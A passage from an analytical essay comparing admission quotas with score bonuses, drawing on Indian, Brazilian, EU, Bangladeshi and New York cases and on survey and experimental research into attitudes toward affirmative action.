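- Parliament amended the Constitution in 2019 to allow the 10% for economically weaker sections, which takes the national total to 59.5%. The Court upheld the amendment in 2022 by three votes to two. The majority held that the ceiling was flexible and concerned only reservations for backward classes.
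- Bihar raised its reservations for backward groups to 65% in 2023, and the state's High Court struck down the increase the next year.

The ceiling has therefore restrained state governments much more than Parliament, which can amend the Constitution.

Applicants from reserved social categories may also compete for the open places within a horizontal reservation. In a case before the Supreme Court of India (2024), Madhya Pradesh had set aside medical places for pupils from government schools and divided those places by social category, but it did not let pupils from the reserved categories compete for the open ones. The excluded pupils' lawyers said others had won open places with marks as low as 214 and 150, well below their clients' marks. The Court ruled for the excluded pupils.

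### Added marks in India

Bonus marks have no comparable constitutional backing, and courts have often rejected them. The Indian state of Rajasthan hired primary school teachers by their earlier examination results, adding 10 marks for applicants who lived in the district and another 5 for those in its rural areas. In *Kailash Chand Sharma Vs. State of Rajasthan* (2002), the Supreme Court of India struck down both additions but let earlier appointments stand. It held that residence by itself "cannot be a ground to accord preferential treatment or reservation" in public employment.

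This reasoning applies equally to a quota, because the Constitution bars any form of discrimination in government jobs on grounds of residence alone. Its general ban on discrimination, which covers university admissions, does not mention residence. The Court noted that earlier rulings had accepted preferences for backward areas in admissions to professional colleges, but refused to extend those rulings to jobs.

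Indian courts have also rejected extra marks based on poverty. Siddiqui's *Supreme Court Invalidates Haryana's Bonus Marks Policy* describes a 2022 rule that gave Haryana residents an extra 5% on socio-economic grounds when they applied for junior government posts. The High Court invalidated the rule, and the Supreme Court dismissed the state hiring commission's petition against that decision.

Sometimes the measure of who deserved help was poor. Maharashtra wanted officials who understood rural life, so it favoured candidates who had passed their school-leaving examination in a village or small town, though where people sat an examination is weak evidence of what they know of village life. In its judgment, available on Indian Kanoon, the Supreme Court found "serious constitutional infirmities" in these rules.

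Indian courts came closest to treating score adjustments more harshly than quotas in a case about medical colleges. In 1984 the Supreme Court allowed colleges to reserve up to half of their open postgraduate places for graduates of the same college or university. The University of Rajasthan instead added 5% to the marks of applicants who had graduated from the college they were applying to. Rejected applicants with higher marks sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a ruling that the addition was unconstitutional, according to a summary on Indian Kanoon.

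But the Supreme Court has also struck down reserved places for groups without constitutional backing. In 1975 it struck down a medical school quota for rural applicants in Uttar Pradesh, though it upheld quotas for the state's hill districts. In 1984 it struck down 25 medical places that Haryana had set aside for pupils from rural schools.

India's national rules let states add up to 30% to the postgraduate entrance marks of government doctors who had worked in remote areas. Uttar Pradesh reserved places for such doctors instead. In 2016 the Supreme Court held that the rules allowed the extra marks but not the reserved places, though a larger bench decided in 2020 that states could reserve places for government doctors. Indian law therefore has no general ban on adding marks, but a selector has to show who authorized the addition and why the recipients deserve it.

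### Jawaharlal Nehru University's deprivation points

Both questions arise in a current case against Jawaharlal Nehru University (JNU), a central university in Delhi. JNU reserves places for the national categories and also gives "deprivation points" to applicants schooled in disadvantaged districts. An applicant can get up to 12 points, each worth 3 marks. Most postgraduate applicants take the Common University Entrance Test, which is marked out of 300, so the maximum bonus is 36 marks, or 12% of the total.

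Sachidanand Sinha, a retired professor who calculated JNU's deprivation points for many years, described their history in *Removing deprivation points from admissions will change JNU’s character, make it elitist* (Chettri, 2026). Students and staff in the early 1970s thought that reservations for Scheduled Castes and Tribes missed other kinds of disadvantage. For example, a person from a rich family in a poor district could have fewer opportunities than someone in a better-off district.

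The first version gave up to 20 marks out of 100, with 50 for a written examination and 30 for an interview. It took account of both the applicant's district and household. JNU later cut the maximum to 10 because local offices could not supply some of the household data, and then raised it to 12. The district index used four measures:

- the literacy rate
- the value of farm output per hectare, averaged over three years
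- the number of agricultural labourers
- the rural share of the population

JNU also introduced five points for women.

Sinha last calculated the index with data from the 2011 census, because India did not hold a census in 2021. When a district split, the new districts kept the original district's points.

JNU dropped the points from 1984 to 1990, after a student protest. Sinha, who led the teachers' campaign to bring them back, recalls that the university then admitted an elite group with no rural students. Admission records from before and after the change would be much better evidence than this recollection.

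In 2026 Amit Mehra, a postgraduate applicant, asked the Delhi High Court to strike down the points and make JNU rank applicants by test scores alone. On 14 August Justice Jasmeet Singh barred JNU from finalizing admissions based on the points. In his order, *Amit Mehra versus Jawaharlal Nehru University* (2026), Singh wrote that JNU had "altered the marks obtained by a student". He said that letting universities do this would destroy the sanctity of an entrance examination, and called it the "antithesis to the whole concept of a competitive exam".

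JNU replied that its founding Act of 1966 made national representation one of its aims, and that its academic council had approved the points after proper deliberation. Jha's *Delhi High Court restrains JNU from admitting students based on deprivation points* reports that the university had already issued 1,500 postgraduate and 451 undergraduate offers. Singh found nothing in the Act that allowed JNU to add marks, and feared that admissions made under an unlawful rule could not be undone.

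The objection to altered marks concerns the method of selection, because JNU could admit much the same people by reserving places for applicants from the same districts. A bonus also leaves an applicant's test score unchanged, since JNU only adds it to the total used for ranking. The question of legal authority is more serious, because a university may need clearer permission than a general aim of national representation.

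Four days later, two judges let admissions continue. Telangana Today's *Delhi HC allows JNU to continue postgraduate admissions amid deprivation points challenge* (2026) gives their reasons. They thought Mehra should have sued earlier, because JNU had published its rules on 3 April and begun admissions on 25 May, and some classes had started on 30 July. The court said JNU had used the points since 1974. The judges also asked how a court could halt admissions without first finding, at least provisionally, that the points were illegal. This criticism seems slightly unfair to Singh, who had rejected JNU's claim to legal authority, though in only a few sentences.

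The two judges let JNU keep using the points without deciding whether they are lawful. Jha, in *Delhi High Court allows JNU to continue admitting students*, reports that they made any admission "subject to the outcome" of Mehra's case and asked Singh to decide it quickly. Prasad (2026), in *Delhi High Court Allows JNU To Continue PG-Admissions Based On Deprivation Points*, reports the same decision. No final ruling had been reported by early December 2026, so students admitted with the help of the points do not yet have secure places.

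A second case, before the same judge, concerns JNU's reserved places. The students' union accepts the quotas but disputes how JNU calculated the number of places. It says JNU gave Scheduled Tribes only 38 of 711 doctoral places, or 5.3%, when their 7.5% quota would be about 53. According to its petition, JNU divided the places into 125 small pools and then rounded the shares within each one. In a pool of six, 7.5% is 0.45 of a place, which rounds to zero, while the 27% for other backward classes is 1.62, which rounds to two. The union says 89 pools have six or fewer places, and none of these reserves a place for Scheduled Tribes. The next hearing is on 18 January 2027, according to Jha.

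### Racial quotas in Brazil

Brazil's Supreme Court upheld racial quotas in April 2012, a few months before Congress required quotas at all federal universities. The University of Brasília had reserved 20% of its places for Black and mixed-race applicants for ten years. The Democrats, a conservative party, argued that the quota violated the constitutional guarantee of equality. All ten justices who took part rejected the challenge.

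Justice Ricardo Lewandowski's lead opinion distinguished formal equality, which means applying the same rule to everyone, from material equality, which means giving people comparable opportunities in practice. Because an entrance examination applies the same standard to candidates who have had very unequal chances to prepare, he thought a university could consider those differences when judging merit. He also relied on the value of a diverse university and on the exclusion of Black Brazilians from positions of influence. He accepted that race has no biological basis, but reasoned that it remains a social category by which people suffer discrimination, so the state may also use it to reduce that discrimination.

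The opinion required quotas to be proportionate to their purpose and to last only as long as the inequality that justifies them. It allowed universities to use panels to check applicants' racial identity if they respect applicants' dignity. A fixed number of places was acceptable in itself, whereas in the American cases even judges who accepted racial preferences often objected to fixed numbers.

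In May 2012 the Court rejected a challenge from an applicant to the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul who had outscored some students admitted through its quotas. In 2017 it upheld a 20% racial quota for federal civil service jobs. Congress raised that quota to 30% in 2025 and extended it to Indigenous people and members of *quilombos*, communities founded by people who had escaped slavery.

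The Court has been stricter about preferences for local people. In 2023 it struck down a rule that reserved 80% of places at Amazonas's state university for applicants schooled in the state. Brazil's Constitution forbids governments to create distinctions between Brazilians, and courts have objected on the same ground to bonuses that some federal universities added to local applicants' exam scores. As in the Indian residence cases, which group was favoured mattered more than whether it received reserved places or extra points.

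The 2012 ruling established that universities may use racial quotas, but it did not decide whether a state may forbid them. In January 2026, Santa Catarina banned racial quotas at universities it runs or funds, and a state court suspended the law within days. Opponents of such a ban can cite universities' constitutional autonomy and an inter-American convention against racism, which commits Brazil to affirmative action and has the force of a constitutional amendment there.

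### Equally qualified candidates in the European Union

The main European cases concern women in public employment, not admissions. EU law guarantees men and women equal treatment at work but allows measures that promote equal opportunity. In four cases between 1995 and 2000, the Court of Justice ruled on how far such measures can go.

*Kalanke* (1995) concerned a law that required the German state of Bremen to prefer a woman for promotion if she was as qualified as the best man and women held fewer than half the posts at that level. Eckhard Kalanke missed a promotion in the parks department under this rule. The European Court of Justice held that giving women "absolute and unconditional priority" went beyond promoting equal opportunity because it imposed an equal result directly.

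Two years later, in *Marschall*, the Court upheld a similar rule for teachers in North Rhine-Westphalia. The rule preferred an equally qualified woman unless reasons specific to a male candidate tilted the balance in his favour. The Court accepted that stereotypes could lead employers to pass over equally qualified women, for example the belief that women will interrupt their careers for their families. It required employers to assess every candidate objectively, using criteria that did not disadvantage women.

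In *Badeck* (2000), the Court accepted three numerical rules for women in the German state of Hesse. The state set binding targets for women's share of posts, but it met them by choosing women over equally qualified men, and it allowed individual exceptions. It also reserved at least half of certain training places for women and guaranteed qualified women a share of interviews. The Court accepted the training rule because a training place is not a job and men could train for the same occupations elsewhere. That rule was also a reserve in the sense used here, since men could take places if too few women applied.

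In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the University of Gothenburg appointed a woman as professor although its selection board had rated a male candidate higher. A Swedish regulation required universities to choose a sufficiently qualified candidate from the under-represented sex over a better-qualified one, unless the difference in qualifications was so great that the choice would not be objective. The Court ruled against the regulation because the rule selected candidates mainly by sex and nobody could say precisely how large a difference would be too great.

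The Swedish regulation in effect gave a bonus of unknown size, while the rule in *Marschall* was a tie-break. No two of the twelve applicants in the earlier example have the same score, so a strict tie-break would not change who is admitted. If the school treated scores within two points as equal, the A applicant with 79 could replace the B applicant with 80, unless the B applicant's circumstances counted for more. The strength of the preference therefore depends on how "equally qualified" is defined, and an employer with very broad categories could give a large preference while appearing only to break ties.

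The University of Oslo reserved some academic posts for women. In 2003 the EFTA Court, which applies parallel rules to Norway, found that this broke the law because it left no room to consider male candidates at all. A 2022 EU directive set targets for large listed companies to meet by June 2026, such as 40% of non-executive board seats for the under-represented sex. Companies that miss the target must use the method from *Marschall* and prefer the under-represented sex when candidates are equally qualified, with room for exceptions.

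These cases do not directly decide what a school may do. EU law separately allows positive action on race, including in education, but the Court of Justice has not developed comparable rules for racial preferences in admissions. Neither body of law covers preferences based on income, such as those in Paris.

### Three different objections

The same rule can satisfy one legal system and fail in another, because their courts object to different things.

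| Legal system | Reserved places | Added points | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, race in admissions | Unlawful | Unlawful | Any advantage for race itself |
| India | Lawful for constitutionally recognized groups, normally up to half of places | Depends on authority and purpose | Too many reserved places; marks altered without authority |
| Brazil | Lawful if proportionate and temporary | Lawful on similar reasoning | Favouring local people |
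| European Union, sex in employment | Lawful for some training and interviews, but not for posts regardless of merit | Probably unlawful if they let a weaker candidate win automatically | Automatic operation |

In India, the 50% ceiling favours bonuses, while the objection to altered marks favours quotas. The ceiling does not obviously apply to a bonus, because a bonus does not reserve a set number of places. If enough applicants from poor districts did well, JNU's points could help them win most of the open places without breaching the ceiling. A quota prevents that outcome but cannot grow beyond the limit. An Indian university choosing between the two therefore has to consider which restriction is more likely to constrain it.

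In Europe, replacing a quota with a score adjustment, or the reverse, would not resolve the legal objection, because both work automatically. Under the reasoning in *Marschall*, an employer must be free to make exceptions for individual candidates. That freedom protects individuals, but it prevents candidates from working out who ranks ahead of whom, which they can do under a published bonus.

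## Why do people object to one form more than the other?

Courts disagree about whether adding points is better or worse than reserving places, and public opinion is also unclear. Support for affirmative action depends heavily on how pollsters describe it, and they rarely describe a quota or a bonus in enough detail for anyone to work out who would be admitted.

### What surveys have asked

*Conflicted Views of Affirmative Action* (Pew Research Center, 2003) reports a survey of 1,201 American adults, taken a few weeks before the Supreme Court ruled on Michigan's 20 points. In the survey, 63% favoured programmes "designed to help blacks, women, and other minorities get better jobs and education". When the question also mentioned "special preferences", support was 57%. A year earlier, support was only 24% for a question that stressed "preferential treatment" and did not mention affirmative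 action or past discrimination.

Pew's margins of error suggest that each version of the question went to half the sample, in which case the six-point gap could be chance. But in 1995 the same change of wording had cut support by 12 points, from 58% to 46%. In 2003 it had the largest effect among white people with no more than a high-school education, whose support fell from 66% to 51%. Among white college graduates, support was 51% with either wording. While 60% of respondents called affirmative action in college admissions a good thing, only 47% called it fair.

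The Manhattan Institute's *Stacking the Deck in Favor of Affirmative Action* compares two wordings used in surveys of Asian Americans. The institute opposes racial preferences, but the comparison is simple enough to accept as presented.

| Survey | Key words in the question | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2003 | help minorities get better jobs and education | 63% |
| Pew, 2003 | the same, with "special preferences" | 57% |
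| Pew, 2002 | "preferential treatment" | 24% |
| Asian Americans, 2018 | "better access" | 66% |
| Asian Americans, 2018 | "increase the number" | 58% |
| Asian Americans, 2016 | "better access" | 64% |
| Asian Americans, 2016 | "increase the number" | 52% |

"Increase the number" describes a result, as a quota does, while "better access" describes an opportunity. "Increase the number" received less support, which suggests that some people dislike numerical targets. This evidence is weak because respondents could have imagined a quota or a bonus under either wording.

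Even a mild preference for certain groups divides people. In *The roles of gender and affirmative action attitude*, 94 business students rated three ways of using test scores. An employer could hire strictly from the highest score down, treat scores within a band as equal and choose at random, or use the bands but favour certain groups within them. Men, and women who opposed affirmative action, liked the third method least. Women who supported affirmative action did not rate it lower.

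### Fairness and self-interest

Herzog, Schildberg-Hörisch and colleagues (2023), in *Who Is in Favor of Affirmative Action?*, tested support for a quota among a representative sample of Americans. In each online contest, six people turned words into number codes, and the best two won a prize. The researchers picked three of the six at random and counted each of their words as 0.9 of a word. Other participants then decided whether to adopt a quota guaranteeing the disadvantaged three at least one prize.

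People with no stake in the result tended to choose the quota if they thought it would give everyone an equal chance, and to reject it if they thought it did too little or too much. Among people who were competing themselves, those who stood to gain from the quota were much more likely to choose it than those who stood to lose.

Suppose the two best advantaged players encode 50 and 48 words and the best disadvantaged player encodes 52, which counts as 46.8. Under the quota, the disadvantaged player rightly wins a prize. But if that player encodes only 45 words, they still win the prize over someone who encoded 48. Dividing the disadvantaged scores by 0.9 would give the right result in both cases. People who want contests to reward equal work equally should therefore prefer a score adjustment when they know the size of the disadvantage. Herzog and colleagues did not offer that choice, and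 a school never knows the size of the disadvantage that exactly.

Support also depends on which group benefits. Herzog and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people voted for a quota for women more often than for an identical quota for players with a randomly assigned colour.

Many people also misjudge what a policy will do. In the reserves experiment mentioned earlier, Pathak and colleagues told participants that they belonged to the favoured group and paid them for picking the system that gave them the best chance. About 40% of the choices fitted a rule that ignored the order in which places are filled but was otherwise correct. Someone who makes this mistake cannot distinguish a minimum guarantee, which may change nothing, from a policy that adds places to those the group would have won anyway.

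So explaining the results would probably change some opinions, but the direction is less clear because none of these experiments offered people a quota and a bonus that would select the same applicants.

### Doubts about competence

Another common objection is that preferences make people doubt those who benefit. In *The Stigma of Affirmative Action*, Leslie, Mayer and Kravitz combined the results of earlier research on employment. The University of Michigan's *How companies can minimize the stigma of affirmative action* (2014) reports that this research covered 45 studies and 6,432 people. Observers rated members of a group as less competent when a policy favoured that group, with a correlation of −0.27. If equal numbers of people rated the group with and without the policy, this is a gap of slightly more than half a standard deviation.

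Observers also rated the favoured group as less warm (−0.28), which Leslie and colleagues attribute to resentment of stronger competition. Members of the group rated their own competence lower (−0.22) and performed somewhat worse on objective measures (−0.19).

The analysis compares preferences by strength and does not compare quotas with bonuses. A preference is strong if it can favour a less qualified candidate, as both quotas and bonuses can, and weak if it only breaks ties. Observers' doubts about competence did not differ significantly between strong preferences, weak ones and policies of unspecified strength. But each estimate came from only five to ten studies, and the plausible range for weak preferences ran from −0.05 to −0.55, so the analysis could easily have missed a real difference.

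There is some evidence that people's reactions depend on the selection rule. Heilman, Battle and colleagues (1998), in *Type of affirmative action policy*, presented 225 students with policies that gave different weights to merit and to being a woman. Many, but not all, of the negative reactions depended on those weights.

Leslie and colleagues found no sign that the stigma was weaker in real workplaces than in the laboratory, although only three of the studies of observers' views on competence took place outside the laboratory. One might expect it to be weaker in real settings because classmates and colleagues can see each other's work, whereas laboratory participants often know little about a person except that a policy favoured them.

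Publishing who needed help could affect stigma more than the choice between a quota and a bonus. Either can cast doubt on applicants who would have got in anyway, such as the A applicant with 86. India fills the open places first, so these applicants hold open places and are free of that suspicion. A school that gives bonuses could also remove the suspicion by announcing which applicants would have been admitted on their raw scores. In both cases, the applicants who did need help would become easier to identify.

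Stigma also has to be weighed against what would happen without the policy. In Pew's survey, 37% of Black respondents thought that most people attribute minorities' success to racial preferences. Such stigma is a real harm, but an applicant rejected for lack of the policy loses both the place and any respect it would have brought.

### Objections to reserved places

Critics often say that quotas treat people as members of a group instead of as individuals. The Argument's *Can a liberal society do affirmative action right?* contends that aiming for fixed percentages of particular groups does not belong in a liberal society and has crowded out systematic help for disadvantaged students. But a flat bonus depends on group membership just as much as a quota does, and a college can set the bonus to reach a target percentage. A bonus that varies with each applicant's circumstances answers the objection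 better than a quota or a flat bonus.

Quotas have also been used as ceilings. In the 1920s, several leading American universities limited the number of Jewish students they admitted. A minimum can also become a maximum in practice if selectors stop looking for good candidates from a group once they have found enough. This risk is serious when people choose by judgement but much smaller in ranked selection, because members of the group who score high enough also win open places, whatever the selector prefers.

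People also object that quotas are hard to remove. The beneficiaries of any reserve have a reason to defend it, even if it was introduced to help an earlier generation. But a reserve filled before the open places can lose its effect without being abolished. If two groups come to score alike, such a reserve, set in proportion to a group's size, changes almost nothing, while a 5-point bonus still gives the group an advantage it no longer needs. A reserve filled after the open places also continues to give an advantage.

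### Bangladesh's veterans and their grandchildren

Bangladesh reserved 30% of government jobs for people who had fought in its 1971 war of independence. As the veterans aged, governments extended this quota to their children and then to their grandchildren. Quotas for women, particular districts, ethnic minorities and people with disabilities brought the reserved share to 56%. After student protests in 2018, the government abolished quotas for the higher grades of the civil service. In June 2024 the High Court restored them.

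Students returned to the streets. They wanted most jobs to go to the best candidates, though many accepted small quotas for disadvantaged groups. Many also saw the veterans' quota as a way to reward supporters of the ruling party, which had led the independence movement. The government had appealed against the court's decision, but the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, defended the claims of veterans' families. She asked whether the benefits should go to the grandchildren of wartime collaborators instead. Protesters took this as an insult, and police and party supporters attacked them.

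On 21 July the Supreme Court cut the quotas to 7%, including 5% for veterans' children. By then the protesters were also demanding justice for those killed, and on 5 August Hasina resigned and fled to India. United Nations investigators later estimated that the violence may have killed as many as 1,400 people.

The dispute, which brought down a government, was clearly about more than the design of a selection rule. A bonus that gave veterans' grandchildren 30% of the jobs would have raised the same question of why they deserved help. But the quota made the grievance easy to express, because anyone could see that 56% of jobs were reserved, whereas working out the effect of a bonus requires data on candidates' scores.

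Bangladesh's 2027 admission policy for government secondary schools reserved 1% of places for children of education ministry employees and 1% for children of staff at 28 agencies under the ministry. On 30 November 2026 the High Court suspended both quotas and asked the authorities to justify them, according to bdnews24.com's *High Court suspends 2% school quota for education ministry staff’s children* (2026). The petitioner's lawyer, AK Rashedul Haque, argued that the Constitution allows special provision for women, children and disadvantaged groups, but not for ministry employees. The petition did not challenge the places for veterans' children or for pupils with special needs, so the objection was to who benefited rather than to the use of quotas.

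### Objections to added points

The judge who criticized Jawaharlal Nehru University's deprivation points thought they altered candidates' marks. Many people also feel that a test score is a measurement and that adding points to it is a kind of falsification. But reserving seats departs from the order of the scores just as much if it admits the same people. And if the test understates a group's ability, the adjusted score can be more accurate.

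The objection to score adjustments is stronger when the score is also used outside admissions. An employer who receives only an adjusted score may mistake it for the candidate's original test score. A school can avoid this by reporting the original score and the bonus separately.

The size of a bonus or a quota can also look arbitrary. Few people could say why Michigan chose 20 points and not 15, and Davis's 16 places and Bangladesh's 30% were no easier to derive from a principle. But a selector can tie a quota to a familiar figure, such as the group's share of the population. A bonus requires an estimate of how far scores mislead, or of how much weight scores should have relative to other aims, and both are harder to explain.

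A bonus does not guarantee a disadvantaged group any number of places, and the group's supporters may object to it for that reason. Some opponents of quotas find bonuses more acceptable for the same reason, since members of the group must still score within a known number of points of the cutoff for other applicants.

### The applicants who lose places

Quotas and bonuses share a more basic problem. The B applicant with 80 loses a place to the A applicant with 79 and may have done nothing to cause group A's disadvantages. Prejudice alone doesn't seem to explain such complaints. *Meritocracy and Opposition to Affirmative Action* (2002) found that people who cared strongly about merit were more opposed to programmes that violated it, regardless of how prejudiced they were.

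One reply is that the B applicant had a right only to a fair procedure, not to the place itself. If the test is biased against group A, selecting by raw scores was unfair, and the B applicant would have won the place because of an error. This justifies a quota or bonus only large enough to correct the error. If the scores are accurate, the argument has to be about access. A place at a selective school is an opportunity as well as a prize, and children who have had fewer opportunities may have a stronger claim to it. People who see a place mainly as a reward for achievement will not accept this argument, and test-score data cannot settle the disagreement.

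Far more people can feel wronged by the policy than lose a place because of it. When the school admits two A applicants, it rejects four B applicants. It would have rejected three of them without the policy, but all four can blame the policy. In Pew's survey, 13% of white respondents said affirmative action had hurt them and 2% said it had helped.

*The Distributional Consequences of Diversity-Enhancing University Admissions Rules*, by Chan and Eyster, also points out that the majority candidates who lose places are those who only just qualify, while the strongest keep theirs. Children from richer families tend to have better qualifications, so in the paper's model richer members of the majority favour more diversity under affirmative action. Poorer members would rather achieve diversity by giving academic qualifications less weight. That reweighting usually lowers selection quality more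 than a bonus does, so answering their objection to who loses places can strengthen the objection about quality.

### Does the form matter if the same people get in?

A reserve of two places and a 2-point bonus both reject the B applicant with 80. But suppose this applicant had scored 82. Under the bonus, the B applicant would take the place of the A applicant with 79, whose adjusted score is 81. Under the reserve, the B applicant would still be rejected, because four other B applicants would rank higher and the A applicant's place would not be open to B applicants.

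Even when a quota and a score adjustment admit the same people, the quota commits the school to a number of places and the adjustment commits it to a number of points. People can reasonably prefer one commitment to the other, since the rules also apply to future applicants. Someone who cares only about who gets in this year has no reason to prefer either, unless the form itself affects stigma, effort or trust. The difference can also disappear with a larger bonus. If the bonus were 8 points, the B applicant would need more than 84 under both rules.

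### New York's specialized high schools in 2026

In New York, the main dispute is over the admissions test itself. *Councilmembers make new push to improve diversity at NYC specialized high schools* (Gould, 2026) reports the latest figures on offers, released in July 2026. Stuyvesant, the most competitive of the eight specialized schools that use the test, offered places to 777 pupils, of whom three were Black and 21 were Latino. Across all eight schools, Latino pupils received 6.5% of the offers, although they make up 42% of the city's public school pupils. Asian pupils received 56.5% and make up 19%.

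David R. Jones, who heads an anti-poverty organization, called admissions to New York City's specialized high schools rigged against students of color (Jones, 2026). Idfresne (2026) argued that the city should prepare more Black and Hispanic pupils for these schools without lowering admission standards. Both could be partly right, because a test can measure preparation accurately even when that preparation is deeply unequal. However, better primary schools will not help pupils who are already 13.

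State law makes the test the only basis for admission at Stuyvesant, Bronx Science and Brooklyn Tech. It also mentions similar schools the city might establish later, and critics of the test say that wording does not bind the city at the other five. In September two council members, Nantasha Williams and Lincoln Restler, proposed that those five schools set a minimum test score and then consider grades, recommendations, essays and "applicant background". They also want thousands of extra places.

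Yiatin Chu, co-president of a parents' group that supports accelerated classes, backs the extra places but opposes changing admissions "with the explicit goal of changing the racial composition of the student body". Defenders of the test say it is objective and strongly predicts success. Similar opposition defeated an earlier attempt by Bill de Blasio, mayor until 2021, to replace the test with a quota guaranteeing places for the top pupils at every middle school.

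The current mayor, Zohran Mamdani, attended Bronx Science. He called for abolishing the single test as a state legislator but changed his position while running for mayor, as Kim (2026) reports in *Pressure grows on Mamdani to reform admissions to NYC specialized high schools*. He now says that one test does not reflect pupils' aptitude, but that the city should concentrate on their earlier schooling. David Banks, schools chancellor under the previous mayor, Eric Adams, says Mamdani could change the rules at the five schools "tomorrow".

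Banks had wanted to make that change himself, but he says Adams refused because Asian families were highly organized on the issue and Black and Hispanic families were not (Gould, 2026, *After being booed at integration forum, NYC chancellor praised*). Adams did not respond to a request for comment. The current chancellor, Kamar Samuels, dislikes selective admissions but wants communities to shape the policy. In October, supporters of integration booed him for offering no plan. Days later, parents on a citywide high school council thanked him for defending parents' choice. One of them, Deborah Alexander, noted that more than 40% of families who had left the city's schools said one reason was that they wanted more rigorous teaching.

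The Montgomery County case has made officials' options less certain. In *Supreme Court case could affect admissions reforms for NYC specialized schools* (Sundaram, 2026), Richard Kahlenberg, a researcher who opposes racial preferences but supports economic ones, worries that a ruling for the parents could "freeze in an unfair status quo". Dean McGee, a lawyer who has brought similar cases, replies that schools could still make changes to help individual pupils, as long as they did not pursue racial goals.

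The council members' plan avoids both reserved places and published points, but it would still have to give "applicant background" some weight. Families could not tell how much background counted unless the five schools published that weight, and then the city would be arguing about the size of a bonus.
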